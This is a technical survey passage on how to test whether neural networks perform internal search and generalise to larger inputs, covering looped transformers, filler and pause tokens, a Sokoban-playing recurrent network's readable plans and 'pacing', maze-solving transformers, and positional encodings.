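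Looped transformers were trained on inputs shorter than 20 symbols and tested on lengths from 20 to 60. The tasks were binary addition, copying, the bracket-nesting language Dyck-1, and Unique Set, which lists the distinct symbols of a sequence in order of first appearance. All four require iteration but no search. During training, some networks always used 20 loops, and others used a random number within 5 of the input length.

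| Task | Trained with 20 loops: any step | Trained with 20 loops: normal stop | Random loop count: any step | Random loop count: normal stop |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Addition | 34.2% | 17.8% | 30.9% | 29.6% |
| Dyck-1 | 84.6% | 51.8% | 88.2% | 85.4% |
| Unique Set | 66.1% | 24.4% | 73.2% | 68.8% |
| Copy | 62.3% | 33.0% | 55.9% | 54.4% |

On Unique Set, the networks trained with 20 loops produced a correct answer at some step for about two thirds of the longer inputs, but their answer at the normal stopping point was correct for only a quarter. A standard extrapolation test would have missed most of this ability.

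The oracle score can be inflated, because it uses the correct answer to choose the step and gives the network dozens of attempts. On a yes-or-no question, a network that changed its answer at random would almost always be right at some step. Luck is unlikely to explain success at copying or adding long sequences, since every symbol has to be correct. A tester can avoid inflating the score by choosing the number of steps on one set of large instances and measuring accuracy on another.

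Random loop counts in training nearly close the gap between the two scores by making the output correct over a range of neighbouring steps, but they do not always improve the underlying computation. On Copy, networks trained with exactly as many loops as input symbols had the highest oracle score, 68.7%, but scored only 43.8% at their normal stop. Kuo and colleagues also trained networks to choose their own stopping point, which gave the best results on the other three tasks. On Copy, that method stabilized the computation, leaving a gap of only 1.9 points, but the computation extrapolated poorly, with 41.3% accuracy at the chosen stop.

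Results also varied widely between training runs that differed only in random seed. For Unique Set with 20 training loops, the standard deviation of the oracle score across 18 runs was 34 percentage points, and networks that did equally well on short inputs could behave quite differently on long ones. So a negative result from a single trained network is weak evidence about others with the same architecture and training data.

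### Looped language models that stop improving at their training depth

Recent looped language models show the same dependence on training depth. *Simply Stabilizing Looped Transformers via Fully Looped Architecture* (Fu, Yang et al., 2026) introduces the Fully Looped Transformer, which makes the output of one loop available to every layer in the next. This change allows training with up to 12 loops, where the original looped design breaks down.

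Models trained with 3, 6, 9 and 12 loops were each run with 1, 3, 6, 9 and 12 loops. Every model did best at the number of loops it was trained with. The model trained with 9 loops became severely worse at 12. The one trained with 6 partly recovered at a higher loop count but stayed below its best result.

Fu and colleagues conclude that the models learn a computation specialized to a particular depth. Their evidence comes from one model per training depth, and they ran no tests between 9 and 12 loops, so they could have missed an improvement confined to loop counts just above the training depth.

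In *ARLoop*, Yao, Du and colleagues (2026) trained models with 140 million and 370 million parameters, varying the number of loops from 1 to 4, then ran them with up to 8. In their design, attention determines which earlier layers' outputs each layer uses as input. Perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text, improved up to 4 loops and not beyond.

The extra loops needed new query vectors, which select earlier outputs. Yao and colleagues trained these vectors on another 500 million tokens while leaving all other weights unchanged. Even with this help, the models gained nothing from the extra loops.

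Outside language, Kavuncu and Hafez (2026) found in *LSTM-UT* that a plain looped transformer stopped tracking a simulated cellular automaton accurately soon after passing its training depth, unless its state decayed a little at each step.

A flat perplexity curve is weak evidence about search. Most words in ordinary text can be predicted without search, so a benefit on the few problems that need it could disappear in the average. Below the training depth, the ARLoop models did gain from each added loop, but that isn't evidence of search either. A network that has learned to finish its computation at loop 4 will usually do worse if stopped at loop 2, whether or not it is searching.

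### Filler and pause tokens

Filler tokens between a question and its answer give an ordinary language model extra computation, but *LLMs are (mostly) not helped by filler tokens* found no benefit for the early models GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and Claude 2. *Let's Think Dot by Dot* (2024) cites the same result for GPT-3.5 and Claude 2 on common question-answering and mathematics benchmarks. It warns that such failures could mean either that transformers cannot compute with filler or that these models had not learned to. Small transformers in the same paper did learn to use filler, but only with training designed for it.

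Developers add pause tokens to a model's vocabulary to give the model extra thinking time. Goyal and colleagues introduced these tokens in 2024, and *Thinking Without Words* (2026) describes their finding that the extra time can improve reasoning. Because pause tokens are new to the model, it has to learn how to use them.

A model trained with pause tokens may beat one trained without them because of the training itself rather than extra computation at test time. *Towards Understanding Pause Token Fine-Tuning Dynamics* (2026) found that pause tokens change what a model learns in fine-tuning, even if they are absent when the model is later used. A fair test of whether extra computation helps therefore compares the same trained model with and without the pauses.

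Several newer models can use filler without special training. *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats*, a post from December 2025, reports an experiment in which Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had to answer competition mathematics problems without writing any reasoning first. Filler such as a list of numbers raised its accuracy from 45% to 51%. Rewording the prompt around the filler hardly changed the result, so the gain is less likely to have come from the wording.

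*Reading Between the Dots* (2026) extended this to open-weight models, with prompts whose five worked examples also contained filler. On a task that requires recalling two facts and adding their numbers, 50 dots raised DeepSeek V3's score from 21.1% to 24.1%, and counting to 50 raised Kimi K2's from 27.3% to 35.6%. Filler placed before the question did not help, as expected if the models use the filler positions to work on the question, since positions before the question cannot take it into account.

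*Reading Between the Dots* also tested this directly by replacing the activations at the filler positions with stored activations from another example. The model's answer switched to that example's answer, which is causal evidence of computation in those positions. But the paper's tasks are fact retrieval, arithmetic on several numbers in parallel, and string manipulation, none of which requires searching through alternatives.

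Smaller models can also benefit from filler tokens. *Expanding Computation Spaces of LLMs at Inference Time* (2025) added them only at test time and found gains of up to 12.4 percentage points on multiple-choice questions. The larger models it tested generally gained less. The type of token also mattered. Using more than 64 padding tokens severely reduced the accuracy of every model except Llama-3.1-8B.

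*Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026) tested 17 kinds of filler on Qwen3.5-397B. On one arithmetic task, none made a difference. On four-digit multiplication without worked examples, the model scored zero with or without filler. With ten worked examples in the prompt, most kinds of filler greatly reduced accuracy, and repeating the word "pause" cut it by 78.9 percentage points.

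Filler made of animal names led the model to abandon the short answer format that the examples had established, so at least part of this harm had little to do with multiplication. A tester who tried only one kind of filler might attribute a large loss to extra computation when the filler had mainly disrupted how the model gave its answer.

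## A Sokoban player that takes its own thinking time and has a fixed-size output layer

DRC(3,3), a Sokoban network introduced by Guez and colleagues, solves more levels when given extra thinking steps, so it passes the compute-gain test. But it has also learned to make thinking time for itself, which can hide some of the benefit of extra computation. The original network can't be tested for extrapolation to larger boards because its output layer accepts only 10×10 boards. Two research groups have trained copies of the network and studied their activations, so the reasons for both weaknesses are fairly clear.

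### A plan that researchers can read and edit

For each square of the board, each of the three layers stores 32 numbers as output and 32 as memory. On every pass, the top layer's output feeds back into the bottom layer, and each layer also receives the encoded picture of the board. The network therefore doesn't have to keep the puzzle in its memory, the same advantage that the maze networks of Bansal and colleagues got from recall. Each filter covers 3×3 squares, so it moves information only one square at a time, but a shortcut also gives every square a summary of the whole board.

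Taufeeque and colleagues trained their copy for 2 billion steps of play. It solves 99.3% of the ordinary test levels and 76.6% of the medium ones. They then trained a probe to predict, for every square, whether the player will push a box off that square and in which direction. The predicted pushes join up to form routes from boxes to targets. The probe had an F1 score of 86.4%, where 100% means no missed pushes and no false alarms. It predicted at least 90% of box moves 50 steps before they happened.

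To test whether the network uses this plan, Taufeeque and colleagues edited the plan on hard levels. They made the smallest change to the activations that would raise the probe's score for a chosen direction to a set value and set the scores for the other directions to zero. The box then moved in the chosen direction in 49.3% of cases, compared with about 7% for edits to the player's own movements. The edits seemed to fail mostly when they would have made the level unsolvable, for example by pushing a box against a wall it had to leave later. When the researchers tried all three alternative directions and counted a success if any worked, the rate rose to 82.5%, partly because there were three attempts.

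Bush and colleagues tried to change the agent's route over a whole episode. They built 200 simple levels in which a box could reach its target by a short or a long route, and the agent normally chose the short one. Their edit marked the squares of the short route as places where no push would happen and pointed the box towards the long route. When they applied this edit to the third layer, the agent solved the level by the long route in 80.6% of cases, against 4.1% with random edits of similar size. In another 200 levels with two routes for the player, the rates were 98.8% and 27.8%.

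These levels are much simpler than the hard levels Taufeeque and colleagues used to test their edits, which may partly explain the difference in success rates. Both sets of experiments support the conclusion that the network acts on a plan stored in its activations.

The plan also improves during thinking steps. Five of these steps give DRC(3,3) 15 extra passes through its layers, and Bush and colleagues found that the decoded plan came closer to the agent's later behaviour over those passes. They also tested the network after every million steps of early training and found that thinking steps began to help only once the plan had become reasonably easy to decode.

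### Pacing before the first push

Taufeeque and colleagues found that six thinking steps at the start of a level raised the network's success rate on medium levels by 4.7%. Beyond 16 steps, the success rate fell slightly, a mild form of overthinking. On the levels that six steps made solvable, the network without those steps pushed its first box onto a target about four steps too early. In one such level, it started with the wrong box and then blocked another box's way to its target. With six thinking steps, it pushed the boxes in an order that left room for both.

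Without these forced steps, the player sometimes walks in a loop and returns to where it started without touching a box. Taufeeque and colleagues call this pacing. The network updates its plan at every step, so a loop lets it revise the plan before it pushes a box. Each step reduces the reward by 0.1 points, so a six-step loop loses 0.6 points and also delays later rewards. Solving a level earns 10 points, and a wrong push can make the level unsolvable, so training can favour pacing if it prevents enough mistakes.

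Taufeeque and colleagues recorded 13,702 loops on medium levels, most of which started within the first five steps. Several experiments suggest that the loops give the network time to plan:

- On hard levels, the plan's F1 score was 51% at the start of a loop, compared with 68% at the same point in episodes without one. It then rose by 0.96 points per step during loops and by 0.60 points per step outside them.
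- Six forced thinking steps at the start of a level removed about 75% of the early loops.
- When a loop was about to begin, the researchers replaced it with the same number of thinking steps. In at least 60% of levels, the player then followed its original path for at least 30 steps, which is as long as a typical solution to a training level.
- They also trained new networks that could choose to stand still. When standing still cost less than moving, the networks did more of it and walked in fewer loops, while the total time spent on both stayed about the same. These networks also solved fewer levels, 60% instead of 70% at the extreme.

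Some loops are probably accidental, since not all of them disappear. A probe for whether the player was in a loop had an F1 score of only 31%, so the network may have no internal signal for pacing. It could pace simply because an incomplete plan does not yet lead to a push.

Pacing makes the standard compute-gain test harder to interpret, because the network's ordinary score already includes the time it takes for itself. Suppose S(t) is the share of levels a network solves after t thinking steps, and the network already paces for a steps. A tester forces it to think for n steps at the start. If these replace the pacing one for one, the network ends up with whichever of a and n is larger, and the measured gain is

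S(max(a, n)) − S(a)

instead of S(n) − S(0).

For example, suppose S is 70% with no thinking, 78% after four steps and 80% after six. A network that never paces gains 10 points from six forced steps, one that paces for four steps gains 2, and one that paces for six gains nothing. All three benefit equally from computation, but the third shows no compute-gain signature because it already gets the full benefit by pacing.

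The amount of pacing varies between levels, and forced steps replace only part of it, so DRC(3,3) still gains measurably from them. Taufeeque and colleagues did not estimate how much larger the gain would be without pacing. A tester can check whether pacing is hiding a gain by counting loops as well as solved levels. If thinking steps remove the loops but leave the success rate unchanged, the network was probably already taking the time it needed.

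The effect of training length fits this account. Most of the benefit from thinking steps appeared within the first 70 million steps of training. The benefit grew a little more until about 200 million steps, then stayed flat on hard levels and slowly declined on medium ones. Taufeeque and colleagues speculate that the network had become better at choosing when to think on medium levels.

A simpler possibility is that the network ran out of medium levels it could newly solve. Its success rate on them rose from 47.9% after 100 million training steps to 76.6% after 2 billion. Under both explanations, the decline should be smaller on hard levels, where more remain unsolved. Counting loops at several stages of training would help distinguish the two explanations.

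A recurrent network can also plan while making useful moves. In the Sokoban experiments of *Temporal Recurrence Favors Fewer Layers* (2026), a two-layer agent started with less complete plans than a four-layer one but caught up over the next few steps of play. If a level begins with a long walk to the first box, the network can finish its plan on the way, and thinking steps before the walk will add little. Thinking steps should help most on levels where an early push can make the puzzle unsolvable.

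A network can also improve its plan with more computation and still solve almost no additional levels. Bush and colleagues trained two other versions of the DRC that, like DRC(3,3), apply nine layers in sequence before each move. DRC(9,1) has nine different layers and runs them once, while DRC(1,9) has a single layer and runs it nine times. With five thinking steps, DRC(9,1) solved 5.3% more medium levels, but DRC(1,9) solved only 0.8% more, which would be eight levels out of the 1,000 that Bush and colleagues used for their main agent.

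Yet DRC(1,9) also has a plan that a probe can read, and editing that plan changes the agent's behaviour. The plan became more accurate over the 45 extra passes from the thinking steps. A more accurate plan still fails if it contains one push that makes the level unsolvable, so a better plan need not raise the network's score. Bush and colleagues trained this version for only 100 million steps, and it solved 84.9% of ordinary unseen levels.

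### An output layer that fits only one size of board

DRC(3,3) ends by flattening its grid of activations into a list. With 32 numbers at each square, a 10×10 board gives a list of 3,200, which feeds a fully connected layer of 256 units. That layer has 3,200 × 256 = 819,200 weights, well over half of the network's 1.29 million parameters. A 16×16 board would give a list of 8,192 numbers, and the layer has no weights for the extra 4,992. The convolutional layers before it can process either board size because they use the same filters at every square.

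The version Bush and colleagues describe has a second fixed-size part, which uses weights made for one board size to turn the summary of the whole board into a separate value for each square. In the version Taufeeque and colleagues trained, this step works on boards of any size, so only the output layer kept the network from running on other board sizes.

Taufeeque and colleagues replaced the fixed-size output layer with a readout built from probes. At each square of the third layer, four small probes predict whether the player will next move up, down, left or right. For each direction, the readout combines the average prediction over the board, the highest prediction, and the share of squares with a positive prediction. The researchers fitted this combination on 3,000 levels to match the original output layer's choices, without changing the recurrent layers or using larger boards.

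The new readout was 77.9% accurate at predicting the network's moves on medium levels, which was enough to let the network play larger boards. The researchers tested it on a public collection of Sokoban levels, many of them with more than four boxes:

| Board size | Levels | Solved | Share solved |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No larger than 10×10 | 486 | 221 | 45% |
| Larger in one dimension | 203 | 38 | 19% |
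| Larger in both dimensions | 484 | 64 | 13% |

The 64 solved levels show that the recurrent layers had learned something that works on boards larger than 10×10. The original output layer had made this impossible to see. In several collections, the largest solved level had three to four times the area of a training board.

Results on the 420 unsolved levels are harder to interpret, because these levels differ from the training levels in more than size. Even on boards of normal size, the network with the new readout solved only 45%, while the original network solved 99.3% of the ordinary test levels. Harder puzzles and errors in the new readout could both contribute to this gap.

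Results also varied greatly between collections. The network solved 14 of the 19 larger boards in Sokoban Jr. 1, a set of relatively easy levels, but none of the 48 in the set called Sokoban. The 13% success rate is therefore a poor estimate of how well the network's planning carries over to larger boards.

Thinking steps made a small difference here too. In most collections, two to four steps helped a little, and more did not. One larger level needed 128 steps, while another was solvable with up to 16 but not with 32 or more, so no single number of steps would solve both.

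To separate size from difficulty, Taufeeque and colleagues built zig-zag levels, in which the player must push boxes from one side to the other through a series of long lanes. These levels are easy to understand, and larger versions differ only in having a longer route. The network solved every size up to 15×15 and none from 16×16 upwards, however many thinking steps it had. On the larger boards, it pushed the boxes through some of the lanes but didn't find the rest of the route.

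This failure occurred because the signal carrying the network's plan was too weak on longer routes. In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque and colleagues later found that the plan's activations fade as a route gets longer. Multiplying the weights that maintain the network's state by 1.2 let it solve zig-zag levels up to 25×25, again with the probes as its readout, so the network already had a procedure that could handle longer routes. Lack of time was not the cause, since more thinking steps did not help, and neither was the output layer, since the new readout works on 16×16 boards.

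### A feedforward network with the same kind of plan

A residual network, or ResNet, adds the output of each block of layers to that block's input. Both groups trained non-recurrent ResNets on Sokoban. Taufeeque and colleagues' network has nine blocks and solves 97.9% of ordinary levels and 59.4% of medium ones. A probe that read activations from every block predicted future box movements with an F1 score of 84.5%, almost as well as the probe on DRC(3,3). They did not report editing the plan in these activations, so the probe result alone does not show that the ResNet uses it.

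Bush and colleagues tested this on a different ResNet with 24 blocks. They edited its plan at different depths, in the same kinds of two-route levels they had used for the DRC. Edits made just after the first block worked especially well, although the plan was easier to decode in later blocks. Predictions of box movements improved up to about the tenth block, and predictions of the player's movements up to about the sixteenth. Bush and colleagues suggest that the network first works out where the boxes should go and then how the player should move.

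In one level, the plan in the early blocks was to push two boxes to the same target. In later blocks, the plan sent one box elsewhere, apparently because the other could reach only that target. This single example looks like evaluation and revision, but Bush and colleagues describe their ResNet results as preliminary. In two of the four levels they illustrate, the plan was still wrong at the tenth block.

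Thinking steps cannot help either ResNet, because the board stays the same and the network carries nothing over from the previous step. It therefore computes the same activations and move probabilities each time. Taufeeque and colleagues saw the same limitation in ordinary play, where the DRC's plan became more accurate over successive moves but their ResNet's did not.

If a ResNet showed no improvement when given six thinking steps, that would show only that it has no memory. The result would be the same whether the network plans or only reacts, so it isn't evidence against planning. The ResNet's plan does improve with computation, but within a single pass, from the first block to the later ones.

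Its output layer also flattens the grid into a list for a layer of 256 units, so, like the DRC, it can't play larger boards without a new readout. A tester could still add boxes to a board of the usual size, as Guez and colleagues did. But neither adding thinking steps nor enlarging the board can reveal the plan that Bush and colleagues found.

### From no explicit search to something close to it

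Taufeeque and colleagues have changed their account of the DRC more than once. FAR AI, where they did the work, already called the network a mesa-optimizer when it announced the release in 2024. It gave behavioural reasons, mainly the gain from extra thinking time. These do not meet Hubinger and colleagues' definition, which depends on internal structure.

The latest version of their planning study still describes the network's refinement of its plan as similar to heuristic search, but now also reports, with low confidence, that DRC(3,3) does no explicit search. The researchers saw plans change over time but found no rival plans held at the same time and no mechanism for choosing between them.

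The researchers looked for the value of each plan with a probe trained to predict the network's own estimate of future reward. When the probe read the whole board, it explained at least 97.7% of the variation in that estimate, but it may have been counting the squares on the planned route, since each step reduces the reward. Probes on individual squares did worse, and the researchers saw no sign that these probes read off the values of different plans.

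The number of thinking steps a level needed also did not correspond to the number of positions that A*, a standard search algorithm, had to examine. This gives some reason to doubt that the network runs A*, but it is little evidence about other kinds of search.

*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, which has four of the same authors and appeared at the ICLR conference in 2026, examined the weights of the same network. Taufeeque and colleagues found that some channels of the state, which they call path channels, store the planned direction of a box at each square. For example, a high activation at a square in a "right" channel means that a box there will move right. The filters between these channels extend a route one square at a time, forwards from boxes and backwards from targets.

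When a route reaches a wall, the filters spread a negative signal back along it. This weakens the route and lets an alternative take over, which works as a form of backtracking. To test this, the researchers looked for planned squares that faded next to a negative signal, then changed that signal to positive. This kept the square from fading in 85.1% of cases in channels that store moves 10 to 50 steps ahead, but in 48.9% of cases in channels for nearer moves, perhaps because negative signals have other uses there.

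Alternative routes also compete directly. On a level with two equally good routes, both were active at first, then the slightly stronger one suppressed the other. When the researchers removed the connections through which the directions inhibit each other, both routes stayed active. This is better evidence of rival plans than the earlier study's, because here the network holds two plans at once and selects one.

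It is less clear what criterion the network uses to choose a route. In another test, Taufeeque and colleagues started the network with two partly built routes of 13 and 7 squares, each two squares short of the target. The network chose the longer route, which had stronger activations when it reached the target. The network therefore does not compare the lengths of complete routes. It usually finds short ones because they take fewer passes to complete.

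The researchers' definition of search allows a network to evaluate plans with heuristics. The path channels seem to meet this definition at least partly, since routes into walls lose strength and the network follows the strongest route that remains. The earlier probe could easily have missed this kind of search because it looked for a separate value for each plan, while in the later account the strength of a plan's activations serves as its value.

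The abstract of the later study calls the result a "bidirectional planning-like algorithm", a weaker claim than search. The discussion, however, presents the network as a mesa-optimizer, this time because of its internal planning process and learned values. The study also examined four more training runs. All four had similar path channels and filters, and most had the same competition between directions.

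They also call their account partial. It does not explain what determines when the network switches from one box to another, or why moving the player one square can sometimes change the chosen plan.

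## Position codes that fail on longer inputs

The Sokoban network's original output layer could not accept a larger board. A transformer will usually accept a longer input and return an answer without raising an error, but it may represent the input incorrectly before any search begins.

### How a transformer tracks the order of its input

In an attention layer, each token has a query vector and a key vector. The better one token's query matches another's key, the more information flows from the second token to the first. This calculation ignores the order of the tokens. Given the list "A B ; C D ;", a transformer in which every token can attend to every other could not tell whether A is connected to B or to D. A positional encoding is the signal that tells it where each token stands. The main options are:

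- Learned absolute codes. Training fits one vector for each position, and the network adds it to the token at that position.
- Sinusoidal codes. The network also adds a vector, but a fixed formula of sines and cosines supplies it, so a vector exists for every position.
- Rotary codes, often called RoPE. The network rotates each query and key by angles proportional to the token's position.
- No code. Many transformers let each token attend only to earlier ones, and such a network can learn to infer order from this restriction.

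With rotary codes, only the distance between two tokens affects how position enters their match. If Rₜ is the rotation for position t, the match between a query q at position n and a key k at position t is

(Rₙ q)ᵀ (Rₜ k) = qᵀ Rₜ₋ₙ k

An attention head that has learned to look three tokens back can therefore apply the same rule at position 20 and at position 2,000.

*Relative Positions Generalize, Absolute Positions Memorize* (Singh, Mishra and Raut, 2026) proves that learned absolute codes offer no such guarantee. If the longest training input has 16 tokens, training never uses the vectors for later positions, so reducing the training error does not change them. They keep their random starting values unless training uses weight decay, which shrinks all weights towards zero.

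Singh and colleagues measured the effect with a two-layer transformer that had to output, at every position, the token three places earlier. They trained it on inputs of up to 16 tokens. On inputs of 48 tokens, the version with rotary codes had an accuracy of 1.00 and the version with learned absolute codes 0.37. The second figure is an average of two very different results, because the network was still accurate at the first 16 positions and guessed at the other 32. If guesses are right 5% of the time, as in the paper's one-layer experiments, this gives

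(16/48) × 1 + (32/48) × 0.05 ≈ 0.37

The break at position 16 would be visible in a plot of accuracy by position, but not in the average. In the one-layer version, the researchers also tried to repair the learned codes without retraining, by stretching the trained vectors over the longer input, reusing the last trained vector, or rescaling the positions. Accuracy stayed at chance each time.

### Two maze networks, Stan and Terry

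In *Transformers Use Causal World Models in Maze-Solving Tasks*, Spies, Edwards and colleagues (2024) trained transformers on mazes written as lists of connections. Each connection takes four tokens: a cell, a connector, the neighbouring cell and a semicolon. The input gives the connections in random order, then the start and the target. The network then writes the path one cell at a time.

The mazes contain no loops, so a maze that joins all its cells has one connection fewer than it has cells:

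| Full maze | Connections | Tokens in the list |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5×5 | 24 | 96 |
| 6×6 | 35 | 140 |
| 7×7 | 48 | 192 |

Spies and colleagues trained their networks on full 5×5 mazes and sparsely connected 6×6 ones, so the list for a full 7×7 maze is at least 52 tokens longer than any list in training. They placed the training mazes inside a 7×7 grid, so the networks had already seen the token for every cell. Unfamiliar cell names therefore cannot explain a failure on the larger maze.

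They studied the most accurate network for each of two position encodings. "Stan" uses learned absolute codes and solved 96.6% of mazes, while "Terry" uses rotary codes and solved 94.3%. Both have six layers. Stan has 512 position vectors, enough to take a 7×7 maze as input.

The first layer of each network assembles the maze. Certain heads attend from each semicolon to the tokens 1 and 3 places back, which are the two cells of the connection that just ended. The semicolon's activations then hold that connection for later layers to use. In Stan, these offsets probably come from the position vectors, since the matches between those vectors show the same pattern.

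This step already changes within a 6×6 maze. After position 100, Stan's heads attend 5 and 7 places back, to the cells of the previous connection, possibly because the list for a full 5×5 maze ends at token 96 and the later positions in those training mazes hold the start, the target and the path. On a 7×7 maze, the last semicolons are at positions where no semicolon appeared during training. If the heads collect the wrong cells there, later layers receive a maze with missing or false corridors, and even a perfect search would return the wrong path.

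Spies and colleagues edited the network's internal encoding of the maze to find out what the later layers could do with a correctly encoded one. They trained a second network, a sparse autoencoder, to rewrite the first layer's output as a combination of a few features. In Terry, a single feature marked each connection. In Stan, two features did, one specific to that connection and one shared by all connections.

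To add a connection, the researchers set its feature at every semicolon to the highest value they had observed for it. This adds no tokens, so every position stays within the range used in training. They tried 200 mazes for each connection and counted only those in which the original path had been correct. Stan acted on the added connection in 35% of cases.

Stan failed when the extra connection was given as tokens. The researchers saw this in the opposite experiment, where they started with the extra connection in the maze's list and tried to remove it by switching off its feature. Every removal failed in Stan because it already could not solve the longer input. Of the networks they trained, only some with rotary codes could solve mazes with more connections than in training. Stan's higher accuracy on mazes of the usual size did not predict its failure on longer inputs.

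The 35% shows that Stan's later layers can sometimes use a maze with more connections than its first layer can read from tokens, but not that they search. Spies and colleagues did not trace how the network gets from the connections to a path, and a network that writes one cell at a time might follow a new corridor by some local rule. The edit also added only one connection, far short of a full 7×7 maze. The other 65% are hard to interpret too, because having a feature active at every semicolon is unusual and could itself disrupt the network.

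### Which encodings carry over to longer inputs

By 2023, researchers knew that the choice of position code strongly affects performance on longer inputs. Kazemnejad and colleagues found that transformers without a position code did at least as well as those with one. Ruoss and colleagues gave each training input random positions, in increasing order, from a range much longer than the input, so short inputs also trained the late positions.

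Random whole numbers still have a highest value, which a long enough input will exceed. Shimizu, Taniguchi and Matsuo (2026), in *Position Encoding with Random Float Sampling Enhances Length Generalization of Transformers*, avoid this by drawing random fractions between 0 and 1 and sorting them. At test time, they space the tokens evenly over the same range, so tokens in a longer input are closer together but stay within the range. On a copying task, a network using this method with sinusoidal codes was about 80% accurate at twice the training length, while one without any position code was about 20% accurate at 1.5 times that length. Accuracy still falls as inputs get longer. *Randomized YaRN Improves Length Generalization for Long-Context Reasoning* (2026) applies random positions to language models with rotary codes, gradually widening the range during fine-tuning.

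Even a network that has seen every position can fail when it has to connect tokens at a new distance. Nevermann and Gros (2026), in *Distance generalization in transformers*, kept every input at 256 tokens and asked networks to copy ten tokens after a delay. Training used delays of 15 to 25 tokens. At other delays, networks without a code did best and those with rotary codes did worst, although no position was new. (In small networks, the ranking changed, and those without a code struggled even with the training delays.)

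In the experiment of Singh and colleagues, where rotary codes scored perfectly, the relevant token was always three places back, whereas Nevermann and Gros changed the distance. Han, Chai and Wang (2026), in *A Positional Realizability Theory of Length Generalization in Single-Head Attention*, explain the difference for a single attention head that selects tokens by position alone. If the head's match score depends only on distance and is highest at a single distance, it can find a token at a fixed distance in longer inputs, but not one whose distance grows with the input. With learned absolute codes, such a head does no better than chance at picking out a target among positions it was not trained on.

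Han and colleagues tested 35 combinations of encoding and task on trained one-layer networks. Only six worked on longer inputs, and a score computed before training distinguished all six from the other 29. Attention heads that select tokens by content can avoid this failure. For example, networks succeeded on longer inputs when the task was to find an earlier copy of the current token and report what followed it.

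Searching a maze written as a list requires attention both at fixed distances and by content. To read a connection, the network must attend 1 and 3 tokens back. To extend a path, it must find another connection that shares a cell, which could be anywhere in the list, so matching by content is the natural method. Path merging, the algorithm Saparov and colleagues found, matches by content once the network has read the connections. A network with rotary codes could plausibly do both on a longer list, while one with learned absolute codes may fail to read the connections.

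Altabaa, Schnabel and Tomlinson (2026) made the broadest comparison in *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test*. They trained three sizes of transformer with nine position codes on inputs up to size 32 and tested them on inputs up to 256. No code was best on every task. Sinusoidal codes worked for looking up an item by its index, and codes based on relative position worked for finding what had followed an earlier copy of a token. On bracket matching with unlimited nesting, only one training run succeeded, and it used no position code.

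Two of their graph tasks show the difference between reading a graph and searching it. In the first, the network had to determine whether a given edge was in the list. When the researchers labelled every edge during training, one network with relative position codes learned to do this for graphs of up to 256 edges. Each edge takes three tokens and the rest of the input takes four, so inputs reached 772 tokens, compared with at most 100 in training. This is good evidence that a transformer can learn to read much longer edge lists than those it was trained on.

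The second task was to determine whether a path joins two vertices. The transformers could not learn it even on graphs with eight vertices, so their failure on larger graphs is no evidence that position codes are masking an internal search. When a network does learn a graph task, whether it extrapolates can depend on the position encoding. *Unlocking Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Transformers via Recursive Latent Space Reasoning* (2025) reports that the choice of encoding was critical on computation graphs larger than those in training.

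### Separating a longer input from a harder problem

A larger maze usually means both a longer input and a longer solution. A tester can change them separately:

| Test | Input | Solution | Likely cause of a failure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Number a small maze's tokens from a later position | Same length, new positions | Unchanged | Position codes |
| List some connections twice | Longer | Unchanged | Position codes, or attention spread over more items |
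| Move the start and target further apart | Same length | Longer | Too few layers or a faulty step rule |
| Use a larger maze | Longer | Longer | Any of these |

The first test needs no retraining and would suit a network like Stan. It is uninformative for a network with rotary codes, because shifting all positions by the same amount doesn't change the output. The second test works for both kinds of network, but repeated connections may confuse a network that never saw any in training. A tester can check for this by first repeating a connection in a maze small enough that the input stays within the training length.

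The third test is easy to build because every full 7×7 maze has 48 connections, whether the solution takes one step or 48. The tester should ask only for the first move, since a longer written path would add tokens. *Boule or Baguette?* (2026) reports a similar test, which trained 100 networks on a path task to answer directly about points five steps apart. At longer distances, the networks wrongly answered "no" for almost every connected pair. A larger task cannot explain these errors, because the test kept the task's breadth and depth fixed.

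A model can also fail on a larger maze because the maze uses cell names that were not in the training data. *Extrapolation by Association* (2025) avoids this by drawing all its mazes on the same 8×8 grid and stopping the maze generator early to make smaller ones. Mazes with more cells still have longer inputs, so position codes could be the cause of a failure.

Position codes can interfere with a test of whether extra computation helps. Adding 50 filler tokens before the answer moves it 50 positions later, which may be beyond the positions that a small network with learned codes was trained on. This is less of a problem for large language models, because a list of 192 tokens is far shorter than the inputs they are trained on.

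If these tests point to the position codes, the tester can retrain the network. The smallest change is to number each training maze from a random starting position, so that small mazes also train the later vectors. If the retrained network solves larger mazes, the position codes were probably at least part of the problem. The tester could also switch to rotary codes or remove position codes entirely.

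The objection to retraining is that a different encoding may lead the network to learn a different algorithm. Enouen and Galhotra (2026), in *Shifting Mechanisms*, found good evidence of such a change in language models. They used activation patching on 22 models to distinguish retrieving an item from the input by its place in a list from retrieving it by content. Retrieval by place was the most common method in all 13 models with the same rotary codes in every layer, while one of the two content-based methods was the most common in all nine models whose encoding varied between layers.

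These models differ in many other ways, so Enouen and Galhotra also compared three 665-million-parameter models trained with the same settings. The first had rotary codes in every layer, and its ratio of place-based to content-based retrieval was 0.30. The ratio was 0.40 in the second, where half the layers could attend only to nearby tokens, and 0.14 in the third, where the other half also had no rotary codes. The third model was better at retrieving several items at once but worse at telling similar items apart.

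Stan and Terry also represent connections differently, although they learned from the same kind of mazes. A version of Stan retrained with rotary codes might therefore solve 7×7 mazes with a procedure that Stan never learned. Its success would show that this kind of network can learn a procedure for larger mazes, but it would be weaker evidence about Stan. Adding a connection inside Stan avoids this problem because it leaves the weights unchanged. A tester who must retrain can first run the same patching experiments on both networks, using small mazes that both can solve. Matching results would make it more reasonable to attribute the new network's procedure to Stan.

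## Search steps that go wrong on larger instances

Even if a network reads a large maze correctly and has enough steps to solve it, its search can pass through intermediate states that never occurred in training. A larger problem may have more candidates open at once, a longer record of places already visited, or junctions with more branches. The rule the network applies at each step can fail on these states because attention spreads over too many items or because the local structure of the problem changes with its size. A rule that is almost always right can still fail over a long run because small errors build up.

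### Attention over more candidates

A search often has to pick one item out of many, such as the open candidate with the best score. Attention in a transformer does this with the softmax function, which gives each item a weight equal to the exponential of its score divided by the sum of the exponentials for all items. If the right item scores g points higher than each of n − 1 equal rivals, its weight is

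e^g / (e^g + n − 1)

For g = 5, the right item's attention weight is 0.94 among 10 items, 0.60 among 100 and 0.13 among 1,000. The right item still has the highest weight among 1,000, but attention outputs a weighted average of all the items, and the other 999 account for 87% of the weight.

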